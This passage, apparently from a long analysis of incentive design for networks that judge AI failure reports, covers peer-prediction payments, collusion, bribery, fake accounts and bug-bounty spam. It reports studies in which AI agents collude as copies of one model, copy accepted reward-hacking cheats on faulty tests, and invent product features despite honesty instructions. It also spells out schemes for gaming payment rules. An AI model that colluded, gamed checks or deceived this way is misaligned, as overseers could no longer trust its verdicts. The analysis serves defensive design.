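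Spot checks can provide better estimates of reporters' error rates. With 200 planted failures, a network can measure the share that a group of reporters catches to within about six percentage points. This keeps the network from mistaking agreement for accuracy, but it doesn't stop copying. Reporters who use the same judge as their peer know what the peer will say, so they can state 100% when the judge flags a case and 0% when it doesn't. They then score an average of 1.08, which is more than an honest reporter could.

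### When the checkers disagree

Planted failures have known answers because someone designed them. For ordinary cases, the network needs a checker, and checkers make mistakes too. If an expert checker is only as accurate as a careful reporter, most of the expert's flags on ordinary cases will also be wrong.

A checker's random mistakes mainly cost money. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on 10% of both the planted cases and the known safe cases, the advantage of careful work over always saying "safe" shrinks from 37.5 to 30 percentage points, and the network has to raise its reward from $133 to $167. A biased checker is a bigger problem, because reporters earn the most by predicting the checker. If the checker tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour, reporters will excuse it too, and a higher reward gives them more reason to do so.

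The checker can't be an AI model that reporters can use, because they could get a perfect score by copying it. Using human experts as checkers doesn't fully solve this. In the preference data that Zhang, Pang and colleagues used, GPT-4's answers initially shared more information with people's answers than two experts' answers shared with each other. A reporter paid for matching an expert might therefore have scored higher by asking GPT-4 than by asking a second expert.

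A network with few checkers could arrange reporters in layers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which trusted staff check only the students in the top layer, and peer prediction motivates the students in each layer below. This extends the effect of a few checks to every layer, but it also passes on the checkers' biases.

The network could also give each checked case to two experts separately and pay for accuracy only when they agree. That would remove many mistakes and keep reporters from losing money when the experts disagree. But reporters would learn that disputed cases never affect their pay, and if they can recognise such cases in advance, they have no reason to read them carefully. For the Philadelphia tip, the answer could depend on whether Anthropic or the police did the checking, and a reporter would want to know which before deciding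 what to say.

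## Collusion among reporters

Reporters who all copy one AI judge never have to speak to each other. If they do speak, they can agree on something more profitable. Most of the proofs so far don't cover this, because they consider one reporter who lies while the others stay honest. (Qiu and colleagues, for example, leave collusion to further research.)

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) worked out what a payment rule can still achieve when reporters collude. They assume that there are two possible verdicts, that the base and error rates are known, and that everyone outside the colluding group reports honestly.

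| Who colludes | What they can do | What a payment rule can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on one strategy for all | Honesty is the only equilibrium |
| Everyone | Agree beforehand on a role for each | Other equilibria exist, but each leaves somebody worse off than honesty would |
| Everyone | Talk after seeing the case | Honesty can't pay more than lying |
| Everyone | Pay each other | Nothing, since the group picks whatever pays most in total |
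| Some | Agree beforehand on one strategy | Honesty is the colluders' only equilibrium |
| Some | Agree beforehand on a role for each | The same, and sometimes honesty pays best whatever the other colluders do |
| Some | Talk after seeing the case and pay each other | The group earns most by reporting what it saw |

The last row mainly covers one party with many accounts. The result for some reporters following one strategy is based on simulations, and the table omits strategies that partly choose at random. Kong and colleagues later addressed such strategies by making honesty the best-paid equilibrium instead of the only one.

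Collusion is harder to prevent when more of the panel takes part. If more than half of the panel colludes, no payment rule can make honesty pay best for each colluder regardless of what the others do, because the colluders can offset any set of honest reports with their own. Jurca and Faltings also simulated 5,000 random examples in which colluders couldn't pay each other. Preventing collusion added almost nothing to the cost when colluders made up less than a third of the panel, but the cost rose exponentially above that.

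### Comparing notes before reporting

No rule works once reporters share what they saw, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose Ana's panel talks before reporting, and she learns that exactly *k* of the others will say "failure".

1. If Ana saw no problem, honesty is strictly better only if "safe" pays more than "failure" when *k* others say "failure".
2. Now suppose Ana did see a problem, and the others saw exactly what they saw before. Honesty is strictly better only if "failure" pays more than "safe" when *k* others say "failure".
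3. The network receives the same *k* reports in both situations, so both conditions can't hold.

The rule that pays for agreement on a shared case and subtracts agreement on unrelated ones gives Ana a reason to copy Ben if he tells her his report in advance. If he says he is going to flag a case, reporting "failure" earns her 0.91 units on average and reporting "safe" loses her 0.91, whatever she saw. Ben may have meant no harm, since two people who want to get a hard case right will naturally discuss it, but the network would be paying for two opinions and getting only his.

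The proof assumes that payments depend only on the reports. It doesn't apply to spot checks, because the expert's verdict comes from outside the panel.

### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A network can do more if reporters only make a plan before they see the case. Jurca and Faltings use panels of at least four and pay a reporter when all but one of the others agree with them. In the standing example, a suitable rule for a panel of four is:

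- a reporter who says "safe" earns $9 if exactly one of the other three says "failure"
- a reporter who says "failure" earns $14 if exactly two of the other three do
- a reporter who contradicts three unanimous colleagues earns a few cents
- everything else earns nothing.

When the others are honest, a reporter earns at least $1 more by being honest than by lying, whichever signal they receive, and honest reporters average $1.33 per case. Four reporters who always say "safe" earn nothing, and any of them could gain a few cents by giving a different answer. This works because honest reporters make mistakes, so often exactly one of them disagrees with the rest, which never happens when all of them give the same answer.

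Reporters can still collude by agreeing in advance what each will always say. If three always say "safe" and the fourth always says "failure", the three earn $9 each and the fourth earns the few cents for dissent. Nobody gains by changing alone. Jurca and Faltings's proof shows that every payment rule allows some plan like this. Any rule that rewards honesty must, for some number of "failure" reports from the others, pay more for "failure" than for "safe". Suppose one more reporter than that number always says "failure" and the rest always say "safe". Those saying "failure" would not gain by switching. If one of the rest would earn more by saying "failure", that reporter switches, and the step is repeated. The process must stop, at the latest when everyone says "failure", and then nobody gains by changing alone.

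The network can make such plans unattractive by paying the few cents for joining an otherwise unanimous panel instead of for contradicting it. The lone dissenter would then rather say "safe", and everyone would earn only cents. But this relies on the dissenter caring only about their own pay for that case. If the other three share their $27 with the dissenter, each of the four gets $6.75, about five times the honest average. In a network that judges thousands of cases, the four can take turns as the dissenter instead of sharing money.

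### Patterns that outscore honest work

Determinant Mutual Information (DMI), the rule that multiplies two determinants, had the strongest guarantees of the rules that compare reports across cases. Its proof assumed that reporters treat every case in a batch the same way. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines what happens if reporters can look at the whole batch before deciding any verdict. Reporters might do this innocently, for example because they feel uneasy about flagging every case.

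In his example, half of all cases are failures, and two reporters always see the same thing. They judge four cases, which the network splits into two pairs. If both reporters are honest, a pair has a determinant of 1 when it contains one failure and one safe case, and 0 otherwise. A pair is mixed half the time, so each reporter earns 1/4 on average, the mean product of the two determinants. If both instead ignore the cases and answer "failure, safe, failure, safe", both determinants are always 1, and each reporter earns 1.

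Two guarantees therefore fail. Reporters no longer earn at least as much by all being honest as by any other joint behaviour, because the pattern pays four times as much. Honesty is also no longer each reporter's best-paid choice whatever the others do. If a reporter's peer follows the pattern, an honest report earns zero on average, while copying the pattern earns 1.

Honesty is still an equilibrium. If Ben treats each case separately, Ana can't gain by coordinating her four verdicts. Her expected determinant for a pair is zero unless she saw different things in the two cases and gives them different verdicts. Those verdicts can either match what she saw or be swapped. Matching in both pairs maximizes her expected pay, and so does swapping in both. Swapping in only one makes her expected pay negative. But the incentive to be honest is weak when failures are rare. In the running example,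 a careful reporter sees one problem and one clean case in each pair in fewer than 3% of four-case batches. In all other batches, once Ana has read the cases, every possible set of verdicts pays zero on average.

The pattern is also much more tempting in the standing example, where honest reporters earn an average of only about 0.003 per batch. If a network scaled the payments so that honest work earned $4 per batch, each colluder would earn $1,400.

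Shuffling the cases separately for each reporter would stop reporters from coordinating on case order, but they could still coordinate on features of the cases themselves. For example, they could agree to flag every transcript with an even number of characters. They would then match on every shared case and on half of the unrelated ones, so the simpler rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated cases would pay them 50 cents per case, compared with 5.3 cents for honest work. One public post would be enough to coordinate this, and anyone who read it could join without identifying themselves. A network might notice reporters who flag half of all cases, but reporters who used a pattern to flag only 8.75% would look normal and still earn as much as they would by copying a shared AI judge.

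### What a verdict is worth to somebody else

The colluders discussed so far wanted only the network's money, but a developer may also gain from a verdict of "safe", and a rival from a verdict of "failure". Jurca and Faltings, like Miller and colleagues, raise the payments enough to outweigh such gains.

Covering the $5 cost of a reading takes a payment of $94 per unit of agreement beyond chance. At that rate, a reporter who has seen a problem loses about $57 on average by saying "safe", while one who has seen no problem loses only about $5.50 by saying "failure", because a careful reporter is never very surprised when a peer flags a case. A rival could therefore bribe a reporter to raise a false alarm for about a tenth of what a developer would have to pay to hide a failure.

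Both prices are far below what a verdict could be worth. If a "failure" verdict would cost a developer $1 million in delayed sales, the network would have to pay about $1.6 million per unit for honesty to pay more than a bribe of that size. No network could outbid the developer this way, because each honest reporter would earn an average of about $87,000 per case and could gain or lose more than $1 million on a single verdict.

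The developer may not have to pay anything. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller for votes in which everyone in the majority earns a fixed reward. Suppose the reward is $1 and the case is a real failure. The developer promises $1.01 to anyone who says "safe" and ends up in the minority, so it owes nothing if most reporters say "safe".

| | You say "failure" | You say "safe" |
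|---|---|---|
| Most others say "failure" | $1.00 | $1.01 from the developer |
| Most others say "safe" | $0 | $1.00 |

Voting "safe" now pays more regardless of how the others vote. If everyone votes "safe" as a result, nobody is in the minority and the developer owes nothing. Voters only have to trust the developer's promise to compensate them if the attack fails, so it can work even on those who doubt it will succeed. The developer could guarantee the promise with an escrow agent or a program on a blockchain.

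The same trick works on the rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated cases. At $94 per unit, if the developer promises a reporter $175 for saying "safe" when the peer says "failure", then "safe" is the better answer whatever the peer reports. If the peer is honest and flags the case, the developer has to pay the $175, but that is little compared with what the verdict is worth to it.

Buterin considers several remedies. One is to let the next round of voting decide who earned the rewards in this one, but an attacker who corrupts a single later round can undermine all the earlier ones. Another is to make voters put down large deposits and take more from the minority when the vote is close, so that an attacker has to promise voters more than the deposit, not just more than the reward. That might protect a verdict worth little money, but to protect one worth $1 million, a panel of five would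 need deposits of roughly $200,000 each. Careful reporters would often lose theirs, since a peer disagrees with an honest flag 61% of the time. Buterin (2015) also notes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attacker big enough to succeed can make other participants want to go along.

He also concedes that such systems may survive in practice because enough people are honest to make attackers doubt they will win. Later work on blockchains is less reassuring. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study bribery contracts that can check cryptographic proof of the requested behaviour and pay automatically. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, distinguish bribes for following instructions from bribes that depend on the attack's success, whereas Miller's bribe pays only when the attack fails. *Decentralization Cheapens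 Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that small participants are cheap to corrupt because each bears little of the harm they cause together. This would apply more to an open network of thousands of occasional reporters than to a panel of ten with reputations to lose.

### Reporters that run on the same model

AI reporters may be able to collude without agreeing on a plan. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play one-round games against each other without communicating. Each copy had instructions to maximise its own reward, and its only information about the other player was that it ran the same model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy and 1 is the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored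 between 0.86 and 1 in four. The eleven smaller models did much worse, and some did very badly when the players had to choose different actions.

Copies of a model find matching problems easiest, and agreeing on one verdict is a matching problem. They may find it harder to exploit a rule that pays for a lone dissenter, because they have to decide who dissents without talking. Coordination is also harder in larger groups. In teams of two or three, with three actions to choose from, almost all of the smaller models scored below equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost, so it's unclear how a panel of them would behave.

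*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players succeed by picking the same answer. Models often matched or beat people, and models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help, and one model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on the list. Models did worse than people when the obvious answer depended on culture, but they need hardly any cultural knowledge to coordinate on reporting "safe".

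Copies may also collude because each expects the others to choose as it does. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was to them, as a percentage. Six of them always betrayed at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Their written reasoning was mostly selfish. They expected a similar player to make the same choice, so they expected to earn more by cooperating. However, GPT 5.4 mini betrayed at every level of similarity, and cooperation fell in games with more than two players.

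Kundu and colleagues prove that if exact copies reason this way, they settle on whichever common strategy pays best. A truthful equilibrium guarantees almost nothing in this case, because it only ensures that a copy can't gain by lying alone, and each copy expects the others to lie if it does. Honesty has to pay better than any other strategy the copies could all adopt. Under the original peer prediction, always saying "safe" pays more. None of these experiments used a payment rule for verdicts, so nobody knows how often AI reporters would act on this reasoning.

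Reporters might also learn to cheat from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

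Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the decision lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, with 20% of agents still cheating, but 82% cheated when the record showed that it had been accepted. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

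All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, a network that publishes which reports it paid for would create this kind of record. If the record shows that lazy verdicts earned money, AI reporters that read it may take such verdicts as the accepted way to work. The network could keep payment records from reporters who are still judging, and release them only after it has checked some of the verdicts.

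Telling an agent to be honest isn't enough when its owner has something to gain. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of their listings, despite instructions to be truthful. A penalty based on customer complaints reduced this sharply, but after their rating fell, the merchants needed a reminder to reconsider their behavior. A payment rule may likewise have little effect on an AI reporter that never connects its pay with its verdicts.

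### Keeping partners apart

The best evidence on collusion between strangers comes from academic peer review. At large computer science conferences, reviewers can bid for the papers they want to review. Some now advertise on WhatsApp, Telegram and X for partners, offering to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, model these deals as a game and find that they should fail. Once Ana is reviewing Ben's paper, a dishonest review takes effort and risks a penalty, and Ben decides separately how to review hers. The deals survive because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the group remembers who kept their word.

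Developers who trade favourable verdicts would face the same problem of trust, but reporters who agree on a pattern of flags would not, because the payment rule rewards each of them for sticking to the pattern.

*Random assignment* makes both kinds of collusion harder. In Xing and Brian's model, colluders can't tell whether a partner has cheated, because someone who never bid looks the same as someone who bid and lost. Random assignment also makes reporters who share a pattern meet less often. Suppose a network pays $187 per unit, so that an honest reporter earns $10 per case and spends $5 on reading. A reporter who flags transcripts with an even number of characters earns about $94 when the peer does the same and nothing on average otherwise. The pattern is then more profitable than honest work once about 5% of reporters use it. Randomly drawn panels are also vulnerable when enough reporters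 collude. If 20% of reporters collude, 12% of ten-person panels will contain at least four colluders, which is above the one-third mark where protection becomes expensive. Random assignment also sends some cases to people who know less about them. In earlier work on conferences, the loss in matching quality was 5% to 15%.

Hiding who sits on a panel makes it harder for a developer to find the right people to bribe. But reporters can advertise themselves, as the conference reviewers do, and quote a line from the transcript to prove that they were assigned the case. The network could pay people to report such offers. In Xing and Brian's model, the risk that a reply comes from an informer is one of the main deterrents to making a first approach.

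Sealed reports, which reporters commit to before anyone reveals theirs, prevent copying but not bribery. A bribed reporter can prove their verdict to the developer by showing it along with the random number used to seal it. To stop this, the network would have to keep individual verdicts secret permanently and let reporters replace them until the deadline, so that no receipt proves which verdict was final. It would also have to pay for many cases at once, because the payment for a single case can reveal the verdict.

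Rules that separate known associates miss colluders who met in a chat group and share no employer or publications. Conferences can forbid two authors from reviewing each other, but three authors can get around that by each reviewing the next in a ring. Such rules are more useful for AI reporters, because the most important connection between them is a shared underlying model. A network could refuse to score two agents against each other if they run on the same model, though it would have to find out which model each agent actually uses.

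Statistical detection is weaker still, at least in Xing and Brian's simulation. The simulated colluders hid dishonest bids among genuine ones, spread favours around a ring, and manipulated the software that matches reviewers to papers. No detector scored above 0.322 on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder with no false accusations. A detector that caught 32% of the colluders and was right in 32% of its accusations would score about that. The damage also barely showed in the average quality of accepted papers, which changed by only 0.002 even though collusion pushed out 70 honest papers.

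Planted failures allow a better test. Suppose two careful reporters each miss 20% of planted failures. If they work separately, they should both miss about 8 of 200 (4%). If they both copy one equally accurate judge, they will both miss about 40 (20%). Real reporters who work separately will share more than 8 misses, since some failures are hard for everyone, but a gap this large would still be noticeable. *Colosseum* (2026) uses a related method for groups of AI agents, measuring collusion by how far their behaviour departs from the goal they were given, whether or not anyone told them to collude. Both methods need many observations, so neither would catch a reporter who judges a thousand cases honestly and sells one verdict.

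## Fake identities and floods of reports

Someone who opens twenty accounts can collude without having to find partners or trust them. Such accounts are called *Sybil identities*, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the problem in 2002 for computer networks, where several computers are given the same job to guard against faulty ones. He argued that, under realistic assumptions about everyone's resources, one party can always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. An evaluation network asks several reporters about the same case for much the same reason, so it has the same weakness.

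### One party as its own peer

Under peer-based pay, fake accounts can raise each other's pay as well as outvote honest reporters. Suppose one party owns 20 of a network's 100 accounts, and the network chooses peers at random. Each of the 20 accounts has 99 possible peers, 19 of which have the same owner, so it is paired with one of them about 19% of the time. If three random accounts decide each case by majority, the owner also controls the verdict in about 10% of cases.

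The standing example shows how many accounts an owner needs before cheating pays better than honest work. The owner can use the same trick as colluders and have every account flag the half of transcripts that have an even number of characters. Under Correlated Agreement, each account then earns 0.5 when its peer has the same owner, and nothing on average against an honest peer. Honest reporters earn 0.053 from each other, so the pattern pays better once

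share of the owner's accounts × 0.5 > 0.053,

which is at about 11% of all accounts. The owner of 20 accounts in 100 earns 0.096 per case from the pattern, 80% more than honest work would pay.

A less conspicuous pattern, which flags only 8.75% of cases, earns 0.160 when two of the owner's accounts are paired. The owner then needs to control about a third of all accounts to earn more than honest work would.

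| What the owner does | Score against its own account | Score against an honest peer | Share needed to beat honest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags half of all cases by a pattern | 0.500 | 0 | 11% |
| Flags 8.75% of cases by a pattern | 0.160 | 0 | 33% |
| Reads each case once and copies the verdict | 0.160 | 0.053 | Two accounts are enough |

The strategy in the last row works without any false verdicts. An owner who reads carefully and submits the same verdict from every account earns more and reads less per verdict than an honest reporter, and the network counts one opinion several times.

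These thresholds also ignore the $5 cost of reading. If that cost is included and the network pays $187 per unit of score, they fall to about 5% for the half-and-half pattern and 17% for the less conspicuous one. Honest reporters' average score also falls, from 0.053 to 0.043, because a fifth of their peers now give verdicts unrelated to the case. In a network that pays $94 per unit, a reading that costs $5 then earns only $4, and every honest reporter who leaves increases the owner's share.

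### Payments that treat many accounts as one

If at least one report on each case comes from an honest outsider, a payment rule can still make the owner of all the other accounts report honestly. Jurca and Faltings set the payments so that the owner's total depends only on how many of the accounts report "failure" and on what the outsider reports. In effect, the network turns that number into a forecast of the outsider's verdict and pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Honesty maximises the owner's total, even if the owner can move money between accounts.

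Suppose an owner has three of the four accounts on a case, and each of the three verdicts rests on a separate careful reading. In the standing example, the network would make these forecasts:

| Owner's accounts that say "failure" | Forecast chance that the outsider says "failure" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 80% |

The first two forecasts are almost the same, so an owner who has one flag among three readings loses only 0.006 units under the logarithmic score by hiding it. For honesty to pay at least $1 more than any lie, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 180, compared with 3.3 for a single reporter with an honest peer. The owner's total for one case could then vary by more than $500.

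Cheaper payments exist, and Jurca and Faltings used a computer to find the cheapest ones for 5,000 random examples with up to 25 reports. Even these became exponentially more expensive once one party controlled more than half of the reports.

The method also assumes that the network knows how many accounts the owner has. Payments designed for an owner of five accounts may not keep an owner of three honest, although Jurca and Faltings expect that they would in practice. More doubtfully, the method assumes that every account makes its own observation, when a real owner would read the case once at most. In the example with three accounts, an owner who reads once and sees a problem expects the outsider to flag the case with probability 39%. Of the four possible forecasts, 60% then scores best, so the owner does best by having two accounts say "failure" and one say "safe". From those three verdicts,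 the network would estimate a 74% chance of a real failure, although the owner's single reading supports only 46%.

### Making accounts scarce

A network can instead make accounts harder to multiply, by tying each one to something that an attacker can't copy for free.

A network can require a stake for each account, as CoEvalChain does, but honest and dishonest owners both get it back. Suppose the stake is $1,000 and the money could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Holding an account then costs $50 a year. At $94 per unit, an owner with 20 of 100 accounts earns $9 per account per case from the half-and-half pattern, which covers the $50 after six cases. A stake seriously deters fake accounts only if the network can prove that several accounts have the same owner and then take their stakes. Stakes also favour the rich, since someone with $1 million can open a thousand accounts while a student may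 not be able to afford one.

Reporters can stake a deposit without giving their names. But deposits are harder on researchers without conventional bank accounts, as *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) points out.

**Personhood.** The network could limit each person to one account. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, found that people used multiple accounts to get around its penalties and spread out their submissions. It then introduced compulsory identity checks for its managed bounty programmes in May 2026. It also requires a CAPTCHA before every submission.

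Identity checks are probably the strongest defence against fake accounts, but one verified person can run a thousand AI reporters. The network would have to register every AI reporter under its operator and never use two from the same operator as peers. The checks also deter the people with the most to lose from being identified, such as an employee who reports on their own company's model. An outside organisation could remove some of this risk by checking identities and issuing cryptographic credentials that prove the holder has no other account without revealing who they are. The reporter would still have to trust that organisation, and nothing stops people from renting out their credentials. Oyama and colleagues add that identity checks shut out researchers in some countries completely.

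**Reputation.** Opening a new account is free, but building a long record of good work takes time. Jurca and Faltings note that on the discussion site Slashdot, ten accounts with bad reputations are worth less than one with a good reputation. A reporter can also build a record under a pseudonym. However, the record has to come from checked cases. If it comes from agreement with peers, someone with several accounts can use them to build each other's reputations, just as they can use them to raise each other's pay.

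Reputation may also influence the people who judge reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,942 published reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne and found 259 pairs with very similar text but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputations. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the reports, since similar text doesn't guarantee equal evidence. An evaluation network can avoid the problem by hiding reputation from the judges and using it only to decide how much a reporter may submit. But that limit would still disadvantage an insider who has one serious failure to report and no previous record.

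**Invitation.** Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub has split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme. In a network that admits reporters only by invitation, the organiser's trust is the scarce resource. Invited reporters can stay anonymous to developers and to each other, but not to the organiser. The network's verdicts also depend on whom the organiser chose.

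A network can use different defences for submitters and judges. An insider who submits one log badly needs anonymity but can't manipulate peer-based pay with it. Judges affect each other's pay and seldom hold secrets about the cases they receive. So it would make sense to require identity checks or invitations for judges while letting anyone submit a case. Without that restriction on judges, someone with many fake accounts could submit worthless cases and help judge them. With 20 of 100 judging accounts and panels of three, they would control the verdict on about one submission in ten, so a $500 bounty would earn them an average of about $50 per worthless case.

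### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Open submissions invite spam. The best evidence comes from bug bounties, where AI tools have made it easy to write a convincing report, but checking one still takes skilled work.

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data transfer program, began its bounty for vulnerability reports in 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". By then, many submissions were AI-generated and false. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* reports that curl received 20 submissions in early 2026, none of which identified a real vulnerability. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had doubted that removing the money would be enough. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that many people who sent bad reports seemed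 to believe they were helping.

The false reports almost disappeared, but the total kept growing. By April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the AI flood, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because AI tools were improving at the same time. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed a similar trend.

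In October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day for a week, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October. He explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that many describe strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The team still has to deal with them because another body can register a real vulnerability if curl refuses to. To share the work, the team now asks people to report everything below high severity in public. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that AI tools, like human reporters, still struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability and to rate its severity.

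Companies that pay for reports still complain about false ones. In August, Apple limited how many open reports a researcher could have, after unverified AI findings filled its review queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) and *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) both attribute the pause to a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. This fits the idea that payment attracts invalid reports, but large companies differ from curl in many other ways.

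An evaluation network would probably be flooded with both invented failures and real ones that no ordinary user would trigger, because AI agents can produce both in large numbers. If the network pays three judges $5 each to read a submission, 10,000 submissions cost $150,000. That comes to $100 per real failure if 15% of the submissions are real, and $1,500 if only 1% are.

Some people submit reports for reasons other than the bounty. In March 2026, Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It traced some of the growth to security firms that were apparently sending weak reports from multiple accounts and using Bugcrowd's decisions to train their AI systems. Lowering the bounty wouldn't discourage these firms. An evaluation network that returns a careful verdict on every submission would give them the same kind of free training data, so it may need to charge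 for verdicts or delay them.

### Deposits, caps and bans

Bug-bounty platforms and programmes have tried a range of rules, which Oyama and colleagues collected:

| Platform or programme | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Researchers must demonstrate that the bug works |
| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report per 24 hours until one earns a payment |
| Cantina | Researchers put down a deposit with each report |
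| Code4rena | Researchers with a weak record may submit less |
| Sherlock | Researchers need a minimum number and share of valid reports to get paid |
| Bugcrowd | Mass submission leads to a permanent ban |
| Node.js | New researchers without a track record can't submit |

Deposits look like the simplest of these to copy. Suppose a finder submits a case to three careful judges and wins $100 if at least two of them call it a failure. In the running example, a randomly chosen transcript wins 5% of the time. If the network keeps the deposit after every rejection, a $5.50 deposit would make random submissions unprofitable on average. A careful finder who has seen a problem wins 41% of the time and would still earn a good average return.

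A deposit large enough to deter spammers also deters engineers who find subtle failures, which are the discoveries the network most needs. If each judge has only a 10% chance of noticing such a failure, the finder wins 2.8% of the time, less often than someone who submits transcripts at random.

Cantina avoids this by keeping deposits only for spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunding them when it rejects a report made in good faith. But someone then has to judge whether a report was made in good faith. Here that means the report matches the finder's signal, which the network never sees. The engineer and a spammer can both report "this is a failure" and both get the verdict "safe". Evidence of effort helps to tell them apart, but an AI agent can produce pages of it in seconds.

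Peers paid to rule on whether a report was made in bad faith could all agree on the usual answer, which is the original problem again. Staff could rule instead, but that would take up some of the time the deposit was meant to save. A network that keeps forfeited deposits also profits whenever its staff find bad faith. It could remove that conflict of interest by giving the money away.

Before taking the deposit, the network has to decide whether the finder exaggerated on purpose, and the Philadelphia tip shows how hard that can be. If a finder reports the tip as a severe failure and the judges consider it minor, the finder may have exaggerated to win a larger bounty or may really share the police's view of it.

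Banning accounts based on many reports avoids having to rule on any single one. Bugcrowd reviews accounts after ten consecutive invalid reports and may suspend them for 30 days if the cause is unchecked AI output. In the standing example, about 59% of spammers who choose transcripts at random would have ten submissions rejected in a row, compared with only 0.5% of careful finders. The engineer who submits only subtle failures would have a 75% chance of ten straight rejections, which is worse than the spammers' chance. A banned spammer can also open another account, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Bugcrowd made identity checks compulsory two months after it introduced bans.

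A network could also screen reports before anyone reads them by requiring a prompt and settings that reproduce the failure, which software can test. Stenberg says AI tools now often supply good demonstrations. But some failures are dangerous to reproduce. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got no credit, because reviewers demanded proof that would have required an actual attack. Reproducing the Philadelphia tip on the real website would mean sending the police more false tips.

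AI filters have had mixed results. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5 classified 82% of reports correctly but caught only 28% of the invalid ones. Accepting every report would have been more accurate, because 86% were valid. For one category of vulnerability, giving GPT-5 similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, raised the share of invalid reports it caught from 29% to 86%. Newer models may need less help, but these results suggest that a filter needs examples of the network's own past rulings.

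### What entry costs do to skilled reporters

Every rule that makes spam more expensive also costs honest reporters something. Oyama and colleagues model this as a race between researchers, who report severe bugs for a bounty, and attackers, who exploit them. The model works as follows:

1. A software company announces its bounty.
2. Researchers join until the expected profit from searching only just covers the cost of taking part. A higher entry cost therefore means fewer researchers.
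3. Researchers and attackers decide how hard to search. Attackers never use the platform, so they don't pay the entry cost.
4. The company pays for the damage from attacks, for bounties, and for reviewing reports. The cost of review is a number *β*, the *triage burden*, multiplied by the researchers' total search effort.

In the main example, a higher entry cost cuts the number of skilled researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. That drop is not a finding, because Oyama and colleagues chose the entry costs to produce it. The model's contribution is to show what follows. The remaining researchers each search harder, since they have fewer rivals, but their total effort still falls from about 9.25 to 3.68. Attackers reach more bugs first. Even after the company saves on bounties, its costs apart from review rise by 1.18. Each unit of lost effort saves *β* in review costs, so the company breaks even when

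*β* = 1.18 / (9.25 − 3.68) ≈ 0.21.

The entry cost helps the company when the triage burden is above this threshold and hurts it below. The threshold of 0.21 is in the model's own units and doesn't correspond to a price per report. It is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack, rising to 0.85 when a successful attack costs 100 instead of 30.

The threshold also depends on the bounty staying fixed. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty never gains from the entry cost, because it can pay less if it wants fewer reports. A platform may also not notice the harm. As the pool shrinks, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to reach a given bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the average success rate improves while more bugs go unreported.

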